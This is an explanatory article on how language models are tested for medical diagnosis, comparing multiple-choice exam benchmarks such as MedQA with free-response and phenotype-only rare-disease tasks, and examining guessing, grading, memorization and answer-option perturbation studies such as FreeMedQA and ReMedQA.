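# Testing language models on differential diagnosis without a candidate list: phenotype-only tasks and multiple-choice medical benchmarks

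## Differential diagnosis and the ways AI models are tested on it

A differential diagnosis is a ranked list of the diseases that could explain a patient's findings, with the most likely first. A doctor forms one early, from the history and physical examination, and then narrows it with tests such as blood work and scans. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also write these lists, and researchers test their diagnostic ability in two ways. The more common way is to ask exam questions that include the right answer among four or five options. The other is a phenotype-only test, which gives the model a patient's signs, symptoms and test abnormalities (geneticists call these phenotypes), sometimes with age and sex, but no genetic data. In the strict form of this test, the model also gets no list of diseases and has to generate the candidates itself.

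Rare diseases make differential diagnosis hard for both doctors and software. *RareBench* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2024), a set of diagnostic tasks for language models, reports that there are over 7,000 recognized rare diseases, about 80% of them genetic. It attributes the difficulty largely to doctors' lack of exposure to these diseases, and the average patient waits several years for a confirmed diagnosis. Clinical findings also overlap, both among rare diseases and between rare diseases and common ones. For example, chest pain, palpitations and swelling fit many heart conditions, and it often takes an echocardiogram or an MRI scan to tell them apart, so even a complete list of symptoms may not be enough to identify the disease.

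There are also few patients to learn from or to test on. The 2,185 case records that Chen and colleagues gathered for their largest task cover 421 diseases, about five patients per disease. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) draws on a public collection of 10,374 patients with 780 diagnoses. Of those patients, 4,780 had a disease that affects fewer than one person in 100,000.

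### Standard terms for findings and diseases

Software needs a common vocabulary to compare a patient with a disease, but doctors use different words for the same finding, such as "fits" and "convulsions". The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) provides standard terms for patient findings, arranged in a hierarchy from broad to specific. For example, *focal-onset seizure*, a seizure that starts in one part of the brain, is listed under *seizure*, so every patient with the first finding also has the second. The version in RareBench has 17,232 terms and 21,505 links from a specific term to a broader one. There are more links than terms because a term can fall under several broader ones.

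Specific terms do more to narrow a differential, and Chen and colleagues put a number on how much more. The information content of a term *t* is

IC(*t*) = −log( *n*(*t*) / *N* ),

where *n*(*t*) is the number of diseases whose profile includes *t* or any term beneath it, and *N* is the number of diseases in the catalogue, 9,260 in their case. With natural logarithms, a finding that occurs in 926 diseases scores 2.3, and one that occurs in only nine scores 6.9.

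The diseases also need standard names. OMIM (Online Mendelian Inheritance in Man) is a catalogue of genetic diseases, and Orphanet is a catalogue of rare ones that also records how common each disease is, where known. The two divide diseases differently. Tuberous sclerosis, a disorder that causes growths in the brain, skin and other organs, has two main entries in OMIM, one for each gene that can cause it, but a single main entry in Orphanet. Mondo, an ontology that links such catalogues, records which entries belong together. The size of a "full" catalogue therefore depends on which sources are used and how their entries are grouped. Jiang and colleagues rank the 8,553 OMIM entries that have an HPO profile, while Chen and colleagues merged four knowledge bases into a list of 9,260 distinct rare diseases.

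### The exam benchmarks

Multiple-choice exam questions are appealing in good part because they are simple to score. Software only has to compare the model's answer letter with the correct one. Most of the well-known scores come from three benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a fixed scoring rule).

MedQA is the best-known multiple-choice medical benchmark. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, collected its questions from medical licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The English part has 12,723 questions from real and mock US exams, of which 1,273 form the test set. The team randomly deleted one wrong option from each US question, leaving four, but a five-option version also circulates. A typical question is a long paragraph about a patient. In one, a 27-year-old man has pain on urination after unprotected sex on a trip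 abroad, with white cells in the urine but a negative culture. The options are lupus and the bacteria that cause chlamydia, tuberculosis and syphilis. They omit gonorrhoea, which a doctor would also have to consider. Many MedQA questions ask for a treatment, the next test or a mechanism rather than a disease. For example, another sample question describes a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis and asks which gene mutation is associated with it.

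MedMCQA is much larger and less like clinical practice. *MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) collected 193,155 four-option questions from two Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training and from mock tests for them. The questions average about 13 tokens (words or pieces of words), against about 117 in the US part of MedQA, which leaves little room to describe a patient. In a sample of answers sorted by type, 22% were drug names and 11% were doses.

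The third benchmark is the medical part of MMLU, a general benchmark that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. MMLU has four-option questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, selected six of these subjects as medical: anatomy, clinical knowledge, college medicine, medical genetics, professional medicine and college biology. Together they have 1,089 test questions. The professional medicine questions come from practice material for the US medical licensing exam, so that part of MMLU is closely related to MedQA.

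All three use accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly, and give no credit for a good second choice. Hendrycks and colleagues took the model's answer to be whichever of the letters A to D had the highest probability as the next token. Today's models mostly write out a reply, and a program has to find the letter in it. In *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) found that their software marked some correct answers wrong because of formatting. Even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when asked for a short answer. The team rewrote the grader to accept the letter, the text of the option, or both.

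Scores on MedQA have risen fast. The best system that Jin and colleagues tried in 2020 got 36.7% of the US questions right. Two years later, Singhal and colleagues reached 67.6% with Google's Flan-PaLM, and in 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.1%. In April 2026, the top scores on Vals AI's MedQA leaderboard were 96.52% for OpenAI's o1, 96.38% for GPT 5.1 and 96.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which averages ten runs per model, reports 96.54% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and up to 96.33% for Claude Opus 5. A model at that level misses about 45 of the 1,273 test questions. OpenAI released o1 in 2024 and it still led the Vals AI leaderboard in 2026, so the test can hardly be used to separate better models from worse ones. Vals AI has stopped running MedQA on new models for this reason. It also points out that the questions have been public since 2020, so models may have trained on them.

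The other two benchmarks are not quite so exhausted. *ClinFusion* (2026) lists accuracy on all three for several models:

| Model | MedQA (US) | MedMCQA | MMLU, medical subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.1% | 85.5% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.0% | 79.1% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.4% | 78.8% | 92.1% |

The best candidates in the Indian exams average about 90%, so these models still trail them on MedMCQA. *From Small to Large* (2026) also finds that the best models it tested fall short of expert level on MedMCQA, and calls saturation "a property of the licensing-exam benchmark alone". Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that a test-taker at the 95th percentile of the US licensing exam scores about 87%, and all three models in the table exceed that on MedQA.

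Some multiple-choice tests are still hard. MedXpertQA, a newer collection of specialist questions, gives ten options instead of four. The 61 models that Warner and colleagues tested averaged only about 24% on it, although Gemini 3 Flash scored 65.3% in the ClinFusion comparison. Harder questions and more options leave some room for scores to improve, but the model still chooses from a list of answers.

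*The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (Yang, Vrettos and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 519 studies of language models in health care, of which 44.5% tested medical knowledge, for example with licensing-exam questions, and 5% used real patient data. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports that such benchmarks give an early signal, but that researchers increasingly consider them insufficient for judging clinical readiness.

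### One patient in three formats

In an invented example, a two-year-old girl has focal-onset seizures, several pale patches on her skin and delayed speech. The correct diagnosis is tuberous sclerosis.

An exam question would describe the girl and offer four options, for example tuberous sclerosis, neurofibromatosis type 1, Sturge–Weber syndrome and phenylketonuria, and the model would pick one. In the second format, the model gets a list of 77 candidate diseases, the length Chen and colleagues use in one RareBench task, and ranks the ten that fit her best. In the third format, the model reads the same findings without a list and names ten diseases itself. The answer counts as a hit if tuberous sclerosis is among them.

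Someone who blindly guesses *k* different diseases from a pool of *N* that includes the right one has a *k*/*N* chance of naming it, because each disease in the pool is equally likely to be among the *k* guesses.

| Format | Pool | One pick | Ten picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four answer options | 4 | 25% | – |
| Candidate list | 77 | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| No list, full rare-disease catalogue | 9,260 | 0.01% | 0.1% |

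The 0.1% in the last row assumes random picks from the catalogue of 9,260 diseases. The model isn't given that catalogue and can write a common disease or a name that is in no catalogue, so guessing without any list would score even lower. Guessing would score higher if the guesser knew which diseases appeared in the test. The patients in RareBench's no-list task have 421 diseases between them, and ten random picks from those would include the right one 2.4% of the time if every disease had the same number of patients. In either case, luck would explain very little of a respectable score.

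Blind guessing on four-option questions adds little to models' exam scores at today's accuracy. If a model knows the answer to a fraction *p* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, its accuracy is *p* + (1 − *p*)/4. An accuracy of 96.5% implies that *p* is about 95.3%, so guessing would add roughly one percentage point. Any further help from the options would have to come from something other than blind guessing.

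### Recognizing an answer and producing one

Partial knowledge helps most when there are few options. A student who has never heard of tuberous sclerosis might still remember that neurofibromatosis type 1 leaves brown patches on the skin, not pale ones, and that Sturge–Weber syndrome comes with a red birthmark on the face. In the exam format, the student can rule out two options and has a 50% chance of guessing correctly between the other two. On the list of 77, the same facts rule out only two names, and ten guesses among the remaining 75 succeed 13.3% of the time, hardly better than chance. With no list, the two facts do not help, because the student cannot write a name that he or she never learned.

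Psychologists distinguish recognition, judging that something presented to you is the right one, from recall, retrieving it from memory without that prompt. A differential diagnosis requires both. The doctor has to think of tuberous sclerosis, check it against the patient's findings, and rank it against the other candidates. A multiple-choice question with four options removes the first step and reduces the third to choosing one answer. A list of 77 candidates also removes the first step, but still requires much comparing and ranking. Only the format without a list requires all three steps, so it can expose a failure that the other formats largely hide, in which a model may know a disease well when someone names it but never suggest it. A doctor would find this failure hard to notice, because nothing in the model's list shows that a disease is missing.

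Free response has its own drawbacks. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond MedQA*, a survey of clinical tests for language models, that it makes the space of possible answers much larger; the international coding system for diagnoses alone has about 70,000 codes. A person or a program must then judge whether an answer such as "Bourneville disease", an old name for tuberous sclerosis, is correct. A free-response test also still differs from a consultation. Xiao and colleagues class exam cases as "precise information" tasks, in which an author has already selected the relevant facts, whereas a doctor at a first visit has to work out what to ask and which tests to order. A tidy list of HPO terms similarly gives the model facts that have already been selected.

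The gap between a model's MedQA score and its rare-disease score can't safely be attributed to the answer options alone. The rare-disease test also covers rarer diseases, gives shorter descriptions and uses a different scoring rule, and many MedQA questions are not about diagnosis. To isolate the effect of the options, an experimenter has to keep the questions the same and remove only the options.

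## FreeMedQA: the same exam questions with and without answer options

Singh, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) introduced the FreeMedQA benchmark in *It is Too Many Options*. It pairs free-response medical questions, which a model answers in its own words, with multiple-choice versions of the same questions. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B on both versions. Without the options, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 39.43 percentage points, compared with 22.29 points for people who took the test in both formats. The study came out as a preprint in March 2025, and *Scientific Reports* published it that November as *The pitfalls of multiple-choice questions in generative AI and medical education*.

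Each pair covers the same medical content, so rarer diseases or less detailed case descriptions can't explain the drop in accuracy. Several other factors could, and lucky guessing is the easiest to check.

### How much guessing explains

The guessing formula from the previous section is *s* = *p* + (1 − *p*)/4, where *s* is the score and *p* the share of answers the model knows. Solving for *p* gives

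*p* = (4*s* − 1)/3,

so a score of 90% implies that the model knows about 87% of the answers. If guessing were the only help it got from the options, it would lose about three points without them. In general the guessing bonus is *s* − *p* = (1 − *s*)/3, which gets smaller as the score rises. It is largest for a model that knows nothing at all, which scores 25% with options and zero without. Blind guessing can therefore never account for a loss of more than 25 points, and the FreeMedQA models lost 39.

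### Hiding the question

Singh and colleagues also tested whether models could identify the answer from the options alone, by masking more and more of the question text while leaving the options in place. With the whole question hidden, the models still scored 6.70 points above chance on average. GPT-4o picked the right option 37.34% of the time, about 12 points above chance, while the other two models averaged about 4 points above chance. Free-response scores were near zero at this stage, as expected when a model has neither a question nor options, which helps confirm that the grading did not reward vague answers.

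A model can choose the correct option without reading the question. The correct option may be longer or more carefully worded than the others. The options can also reveal the topic. In the MedQA question about the man with pain on urination, two of the four options point to sexually transmitted infections, chlamydia and syphilis. Chlamydia is much more common than syphilis, so it would be a sensible guess. A model may also remember the question from training. The masking study does not distinguish between these possibilities.

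These cues are too weak to explain the loss. If a model chose the right option for 37.34% of the questions it did not know, instead of 25%, a score of 90% would imply that it knew 84% of the answers, and it would lose six points without the options rather than three. So unless the free-response test is unfair, most of the benefit of having options must come from reading them together with the question. The model can rule out options that do not fit the patient, or recognize an answer it would not have thought of.

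### Twelve newer models

The three FreeMedQA models are now old. In November 2026, *From Small to Large* repeated the comparison with a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers. It used 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets, a bank of practice cases for the US licensing exam, each asked with and without its four options. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 served as the LLM judge, deciding whether each free response matched the reference answer. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% with options to 50.9% without them, and every model lost at least 23 percentage points.

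The table shows some of the models. The third column applies the guessing formula to the multiple-choice score to estimate what the free-response score would be if the options helped only by allowing blind guesses.

| Model | With options | Expected without guessing | Without options | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8% | 86.4% | 65.9% | 23.9 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 89.6% | 86.1% | 60.7% | 28.9 |
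| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.9% | 85.2% | 60.0% | 28.9 |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.1% | 81.5% | 48.5% | 37.6 |
| MedGemma 4B | 78.8% | 71.7% | 38.8% | 40.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 50.4% | 30.1% | 32.6 |
| Mean of all twelve | 82.3% | 76.4% | 50.9% | 31.3 |

Guessing accounts for about 6 of the 31 points. The averages also show roughly how much the options help when a model cannot produce the answer. The models failed 49.1% of the questions in free response. To reach 82.3% with options, they must have picked the right option on at least 64% of those failed questions. A model that always eliminated two of the three wrong options and guessed between the remaining two would average 50%.

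The two MedGemma models, which Google trained for medicine, lost the most points. *From Small to Large* suggests that medical training makes models rely more on the options. The study's cost records, which count the tokens in each prompt and reply, suggest another explanation: most models wrote far less when they had no options. MedGemma 27B went from about 1,600 tokens per question to about 180, and Qwen 3.5 9B from 5,700 to 530. The three models whose token counts shrank most, by a factor of about nine or more, also had the three largest losses. They may have done worse partly because they reasoned less before answering. Shorter reasoning can't explain all the losses, though, because Qwen 3.7 Plus used only about a quarter fewer tokens per question and still lost 28.9 points.

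### Questions that need their options

Some exam questions make little sense without their options. One MedMCQA item asks for "the true statement" about a baby molar. Many statements about that tooth are true, so a model without the options can give a correct answer that doesn't match the answer key. *From Small to Large* used all 2,576 questions, including this one, both with and without options. Removing the options lowered scores by an average of 35.6 points on MedMCQA, where questions are short, and by about 28.5 points on each of the two sets that describe patients at length.

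The loss should be smaller on questions that ask for a diagnosis, because a well-described case usually has one best diagnosis but may have several reasonable treatments or next tests. *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions* (Baskaran, Sirikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4 on 191 practice questions for the UK licensing exam, with and without the five options, and found this pattern. A doctor graded the replies. In June 2023, GPT-4 lost 35 points on the 43 questions about managing a patient, 30 points on the 27 about which test to order, and 7 points on the 57 that asked for a diagnosis.

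Other models lose more than seven points on diagnosis. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, several of them small, on 1,035 cases, all diagnostic. Each model received a case in parts over several turns and was then asked for the diagnosis with or without options. The models averaged 76.9% with options and 57.0% without. On the MedMCQA cases they lost 14.1 points, far less than the 35.6 points that the twelve models lost on MedMCQA questions of all kinds. The largest loss, 35.4 points, was on a public set of skin cases. Skin diseases often resemble each other, and four options remove most of the lookalikes.

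Questions that depend on their options therefore inflate the headline losses, probably by a good deal, but they don't explain why models lose 20 points on cases that ask only for a diagnosis.

### Strict and lenient graders

A strict grader would also widen the gap by rejecting correct answers that were worded in unfamiliar ways. The judge in *From Small to Large* does not seem to have done this often. An outside expert, a veterinarian with clinical training, reviewed 50 of its verdicts, agreed with all 25 rejections and 24 of the 25 acceptances, and rated the other acceptance borderline. The expert saw the judge's verdict and reasoning before rating them, which tends to raise agreement. Because the sample included only 25 rejections, the true error rate among rejections could be as high as about 11%. Correcting for that would add five or six points to the free-response average, but even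 a six-point correction would leave a loss of 25 points.

The grading in ROUNDS probably erred in the other direction, by being too lenient. GPT-5-mini graded the model's answers by matching them to the original options. Two resident physicians, who did not know GPT-5-mini's decisions, confirmed only 68.7% of the matches it had accepted, and Fang and colleagues report that it rarely missed a valid one. Accepting invalid matches raises the free-response score, so the true loss in ROUNDS may be larger than 20 points.

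Doctors also disagree about how to grade free responses. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had ten physicians mark models' answers to German exam-style questions. Any two of them agreed on about 84% of the answers. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, averaged 0.61. The best LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' consensus about as well as an individual physician did. But four of the five models that graded their own answers scored them 8 to 16 points higher than judges from other model families did. *From Small to Large* avoids this particular bias because none of its twelve models comes from Anthropic, which developed its judge.

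*The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* (Bajwa, Hoyt and colleagues, 2026) reports the smallest losses. In this study, clinicians graded answers to 162 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. Without the options, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 80.9% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 90.7% to 88.9%, but neither change was statistically significant. The clinicians judged 17 of Gemini's 18 free-response errors to be reasonable answers that differed from the key.

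This is the best evidence that a strong model may need the options very little, but the test was generous. The prompt asked for a diagnosis and a differential, so the model could mention several diseases, and one clinician reviewed each reply. The team removed the closing question along with the options, yet DeepSeek R1 got credit for eight of the nine statistics questions, which is hard to understand if it received only a vignette and a request for a diagnosis. These models probably lose more than the measured two to six points without the options, though nobody has regraded the answers to check.

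### People lose points too

Medical educators have argued about answer formats for decades. *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions on a high-stakes test* describes both positions. Some researchers hold that the format affects what an exam measures less than people tend to think. Others say that students who practise on many past questions learn to spot the right option without understanding the topic deeply, which does not improve their ability to diagnose a patient.

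The evidence that students score lower without options is fairly good but not large. Sher, Arshad and colleagues (2026), in *Very short answer questions vs. multiple choice questions in health professions education*, pooled scores from 1,191 students in six groups. Five groups scored lower, by an average of 0.86 standard deviations, when they had to write an answer of one to four words. The sixth scored much higher, and including it made the overall difference no longer significant. The investigators who studied that group marked the written answers by hand, so generous marking is one possible reason.

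The human result in FreeMedQA is a partial control for the objections above. If a question has no single right answer without its options, people will do worse on it too, and a strict grader who treats everyone alike will lower their scores as well. The models' accuracy fell about 17 points more than people's did, and a flaw that affects both equally can't explain that difference.

The figure of 17 is still rough. A person who scores 60% with the options can lose fewer points without them than a model that scores 85%. People have also read about fewer diseases than a model has, so they may recognize fewer names among the options.

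### Whether the models have seen the questions

Models may also remember answers from public exam questions in their training data. *From Small to Large* cites an earlier experiment in which researchers hid one wrong option in each MMLU question and asked GPT-4 to fill it in. GPT-4 produced the exact option 57% of the time, which is hard to explain unless it had trained on the questions.

In its own test, *From Small to Large* gave each model only the four options and asked it to write the question they belonged to. The LLM judge decided whether the reconstructed question tested the same thing as the original. Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded on 26.8% of the questions and Llama 3.1 8B on 9.3%. A success does not prove that the model had seen the question, because the options may reveal the topic. In a check of 120 successful reconstructions, two AI raters judged that 107 could be inferred from the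 options and textbook knowledge, and found none with a distinctive detail that could only have come from memory. The same kind of inference may help explain GPT-4o's score on FreeMedQA with the question hidden, since a model that can infer the likely question from the options can then try to answer it.

The models did score higher on the questions they could reconstruct:

| | With options | Without options | Loss (points) |
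|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the model could reconstruct | 88.4% | 62.9% | 25.5 |
| Questions it could not | 81.0% | 48.4% | 32.6 |

Part of the advantage is that the questions in the top row are easier. When the researchers compared different models on the same question, the models that could reconstruct it were not significantly more likely to answer it correctly. The loss is also larger on the questions that models could not reconstruct, so familiarity with the questions does not seem to cause the gap.

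A more direct test for memorized text also found little. The researchers gave each model the first halves of 180 questions and asked it to continue them, sometimes naming the benchmark. Naming it did not make the continuations match the real text better, and only 14 of 4,320 continuations were close to word for word. Most questions were therefore probably not memorized verbatim, but a model could still remember an answer without the wording. Remembering the disease would help it in both formats, while remembering only the letter would help only on the multiple-choice version. Tests that alter the options are better at detecting memorized letters.

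### Whether the gap has narrowed

The gap between scores with and without answer options has probably narrowed for the strongest models. Baskaran and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison over time, because they retested GPT-4 on the same 191 questions in December 2024, after OpenAI had updated it. Its score rose from 88.0% to 93.7% with options and from 68.1% to 81.7% without them, so the gap shrank from 20 percentage points to 12. On diagnosis questions, it shrank from 7 points to 5. The paper reports a p-value of 1.00 for the free-response improvement, which would mean no evidence of change, but that must be an error. In the test the team used, a net gain of 26 questions out of 191 gives a p-value of about 0.01 at most, however the individual answers changed.

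Results can be compared only loosely across studies because the questions and graders differ. Without answer options, the FreeMedQA models lost an average of 39 points in 2025, and the twelve 2026 models lost an average of 31, ranging from 24 to 40. The best of the twelve, GPT-5.6 Luna, lost 18 points on the MedQA questions, falling from 94.7% to 76.5%. GPT-5-mini lost 19 points on the MedQA cases in ROUNDS, although Fang and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning.

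Smaller models, which hospitals can run on their own computers, do worse than larger ones, especially without answer options. In *From Small to Large*, the larger model of each pair scored an average of 10.1 points higher than the smaller one with options and 13.4 points higher without them, so a hospital that chose between them on multiple-choice scores would underestimate the difference without options.

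## ReMedQA and related tests: what happens when the answer options change

A model that knows the answer to an exam question should still give it when the options are reordered or relabeled, but a model may change its answer if it has memorized the letter or picks whichever option sounds best. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests for this with 3,154 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical part of MMLU. Eleven models answered each question in seven versions: the standard one, five with altered options, and an open one without options.

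The open version needs questions that make sense without answer options, so GPT-4.1 rewrote the last sentence of each question and dropped those it could not convert, such as "all of the following except" questions. This removed only 14 of MedQA's 1,273 test questions, but more than a quarter of MedMCQA's.

### One question in seven versions

One example in the paper describes a muscle cell beating in a dish and asks which step the cell most directly needs in order to relax. The options are (A) sodium flows in, (B) calcium flows in from the cell's internal store, (C) calcium flows out, and (D) calcium flows in from outside. The correct answer is C.

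| Version | What changes | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | C |
| Fixed Position | The correct option always comes last | D |
| No Labels | The options have no letters | The text of the correct option |
| Roman Numerals | I to IV replace A to D | III |
| Select Incorrect | The model must pick the three wrong options | A, B and D |
| None Provided | "None of the provided options" replaces the correct option | C |
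| Open | There are no options | Any wording that means calcium flows out |

The benchmark has two measures. ReAcc is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in all seven versions. ReCon is the share on which its seven answers agree, whether they are right or wrong. A model that insisted every time that sodium flows in would fail this question on ReAcc and pass it on ReCon. If *a*ᵥ(*x*) is the model's answer to version *v* of question *x*, translated back to the original options, and *g*(*x*) is the correct option, then over *N* questions

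ReAcc = (1/*N*) Σ 1[ *a*ᵥ(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for every *v* ]

ReCon = (1/*N*) Σ 1[ *a*ᵥ(*x*) is the same for every *v* ]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Seven correct answers always agree, so ReAcc can't exceed ReCon. One slip in seven is enough to fail a question on either measure.

Two LLM judges score the open answers. Qwen3-32B compares each answer with the four original options and picks the one that matches, or reports that none clearly does. If none does, Gemini 2.5 Flash decides whether the answer is valid anyway, with GPT-5-mini taking over when the answer is Gemini's own. The muscle question shows why this second step is useful. Muscle cells relax largely by pumping calcium back into their internal store, so a model could give that correct answer without matching any of the options.

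People who checked 300 of the matches agreed with 95.5%. A medical expert reviewed 200 of Gemini's decisions and rated 81% fully correct, 7% partly acceptable and the rest wrong. At most 10% of the answers in any dataset went to Gemini, so its errors affect about one answer in a hundred.

### How much the answers changed

The table gives each model's accuracy on three of the versions and its two reliability scores, averaged over the three source benchmarks. GPT-OSS is OpenAI's family of downloadable models. Med42, MediPhi and MedGemma are medical versions of the models listed just above them.

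| Model | Standard | Open | None Provided | ReAcc | ReCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.6% | 85.8% | 64.1% | 58.0% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.9% | 84.6% | 55.2% | 45.6% | 50.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 87.1% | 83.3% | 63.5% | 54.1% | 61.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.4% | 79.9% | 42.0% | 35.8% | 39.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 82.3% | 78.6% | 54.4% | 43.4% | 49.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.6% | 70.6% | 30.1% | 8.9% | 17.3% |
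| Med42 8B | 65.4% | 72.0% | 29.4% | 12.9% | 19.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.2% | 73.1% | 36.0% | 14.8% | 20.0% |
| MediPhi 3.8B | 62.6% | 72.1% | 25.1% | 11.6% | 15.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.6% | 67.5% | 15.0% | 6.3% | 9.2% |
| MedGemma 4B | 64.6% | 69.9% | 5.9% | 3.3% | 6.2% |

The ReAcc scores are low mostly because of one version, None Provided, which all eleven models found hardest. A model's ReAcc can't be higher than its accuracy on its hardest version. GPT-5-mini scored 64.1% on None Provided, so its ReAcc of 58.0% is only about six points below the maximum possible. Without None Provided, its ReAcc rises to 72.4% and its ReCon to 82.7%.

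Cosmetic changes hurt performance much less. Moving the correct option to the last position changed the five large models' scores by at most 1.5 points, and option order seems to have about as little effect on newer models. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, shuffled the options of 100 MedQA questions for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. For three of the four, the results were precise enough to rule out a change of more than five points. A model that had memorized only the letters of the correct answers would have done far worse after the shuffle, so memorizing letters can't explain much of today's MedQA scores.

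When ReMedQA labelled the answer options with Roman numerals, the three OpenAI models lost 5 to 10 points, while the other eight changed by about one point at most. This looks more like a problem with reading the models' replies than a gap in medical knowledge.

Cocchieri and colleagues also conclude that medical training does not make models more reliable, but this conclusion depends heavily on the None Provided version of the test. When that version is included, MediPhi and MedGemma have lower ReAcc scores than the general models they came from, but when it is excluded, all three medical models score higher than their general counterparts. The researchers suggest that medical training teaches a model to answer as if one of the options must be right.

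### Does multiple choice underrate small models?

On the open version, which has no answer options, the five large models scored 2.5 to 4.8 points lower than on the standard version, but the six small ones scored 5 to 12 points higher. The average gap between the two groups shrank from 23 points to 12. Cocchieri and colleagues infer that multiple choice inflates the scores of large models and can underestimate small ones, because plausible wrong options lead a small model away from an answer it would have produced without them.

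In *From Small to Large*, by contrast, every model scored much lower without options, and the smaller models' scores fell more on average. Both studies tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but they used different releases. With options, Llama 3 scored 65.6% in ReMedQA and Llama 3.1 scored 62.8% in *From Small to Large*. Without options, they scored 70.6% and 30.1%. Two closely related models are unlikely to differ by 40 points without options and only three with them, so the larger gap must come mostly from how the studies ran or graded the test.

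The choice of questions can't be the main reason, at least on MedQA, because ReMedQA kept 99% of them. Grading is a more likely reason. In *From Small to Large*, the judge compared each answer with the answer key. ReMedQA's judge looked for the best match among all four options, the method that proved too lenient in ROUNDS. For example, one MedQA question describes a man whose kidneys fail two weeks after a heart procedure. The options are cholesterol embolization, renal papillary necrosis and two inflammatory diseases of the blood vessels. If a model wrote only "an embolism from the procedure", a judge with the options could match it to cholesterol embolization, since no other option is an embolism. A judge with only the key might reject it as too vague. The options would then still help the model, through the judge. The people who checked the 300 matches could have agreed with every such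 decision, so the 95.5% doesn't rule this out.

The amount of reasoning may also have differed. ReMedQA prompted its small models to think step by step in both formats, whereas in *From Small to Large*, Llama 3.1 8B used about a quarter as many tokens per question without the options as with them.

*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) also gives evidence against the idea that small models do better without options. It tested 21 models on altered exam questions, some of them translated into English. Llama 3 8B averaged 41.8% on the original exams and 23.5% on the open questions, while the best model, Qwen3.5-122B, averaged 75.1% and 63.1%. The open questions are only a subset of the exams, so these differences are rough, but the small model again lost more. The LLM judge was more lenient than medical experts, accepting 270 of 743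 sample answers when the experts accepted 220. ReMedQA's result for small models is therefore doubtful until someone regrades the same answers by both methods.

### When the correct answer is missing

A separate experiment supports the finding of large losses on None Provided. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". After a clinician checked that this was now the right choice, 68 questions remained. Six models were told to reason step by step and answered both the original and modified forms of these questions.

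| Model | Original | Altered | Drop (points) | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 | 9.5% |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 | 16.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 | 36.5% |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 | 43.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 | 47.3% |

The drops that the paper calls "relative" are in percentage points. DeepSeek-R1, for example, went from 63 correct answers to 57, and six questions out of 68 is 8.8%. The text also attributes three of the drops to the wrong models, though the table is consistent. The confidence intervals are suspect too, because every bound is a multiple of 1/74, which suggests the team calculated them on 74 questions instead of 68. These problems don't change the broad result that DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason at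 length before answering, held up best, though DeepSeek-R1 led o3-mini by only three questions on the altered set.

Bedi and colleagues go too far in arguing that a model that reasons should do equally well on both forms, and that a drop suggests pattern matching. To choose "none", a model has to be confident that the other three options are wrong, whereas the original question only requires it to find the best of four. Exams also train people to pick the best available answer. Neither this study nor ReMedQA tested doctors on the altered questions, so it's unclear how many points a person would lose.

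Some altered questions may also have no clearly correct answer. A second-best treatment can become defensible once the best one is removed, which may be why 32 of the 100 questions failed the clinician's check. ReMedQA made the same substitution in thousands of questions without such a check. In a rough comparison, Llama 3.3 70B, which both teams tested, scored 42.6% on the 68 checked questions and 41.7% on ReMedQA's unchecked MedQA set, so flawed questions are probably not the main reason scores fell.

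A bigger weakness is that "none" is always correct in these tests, so a model biased toward that option gets full credit for choosing it. Of the models Lasik and colleagues tested, only MediPhi improved on the altered Polish questions, and they traced the gain to its overuse of "None of the answers is correct".

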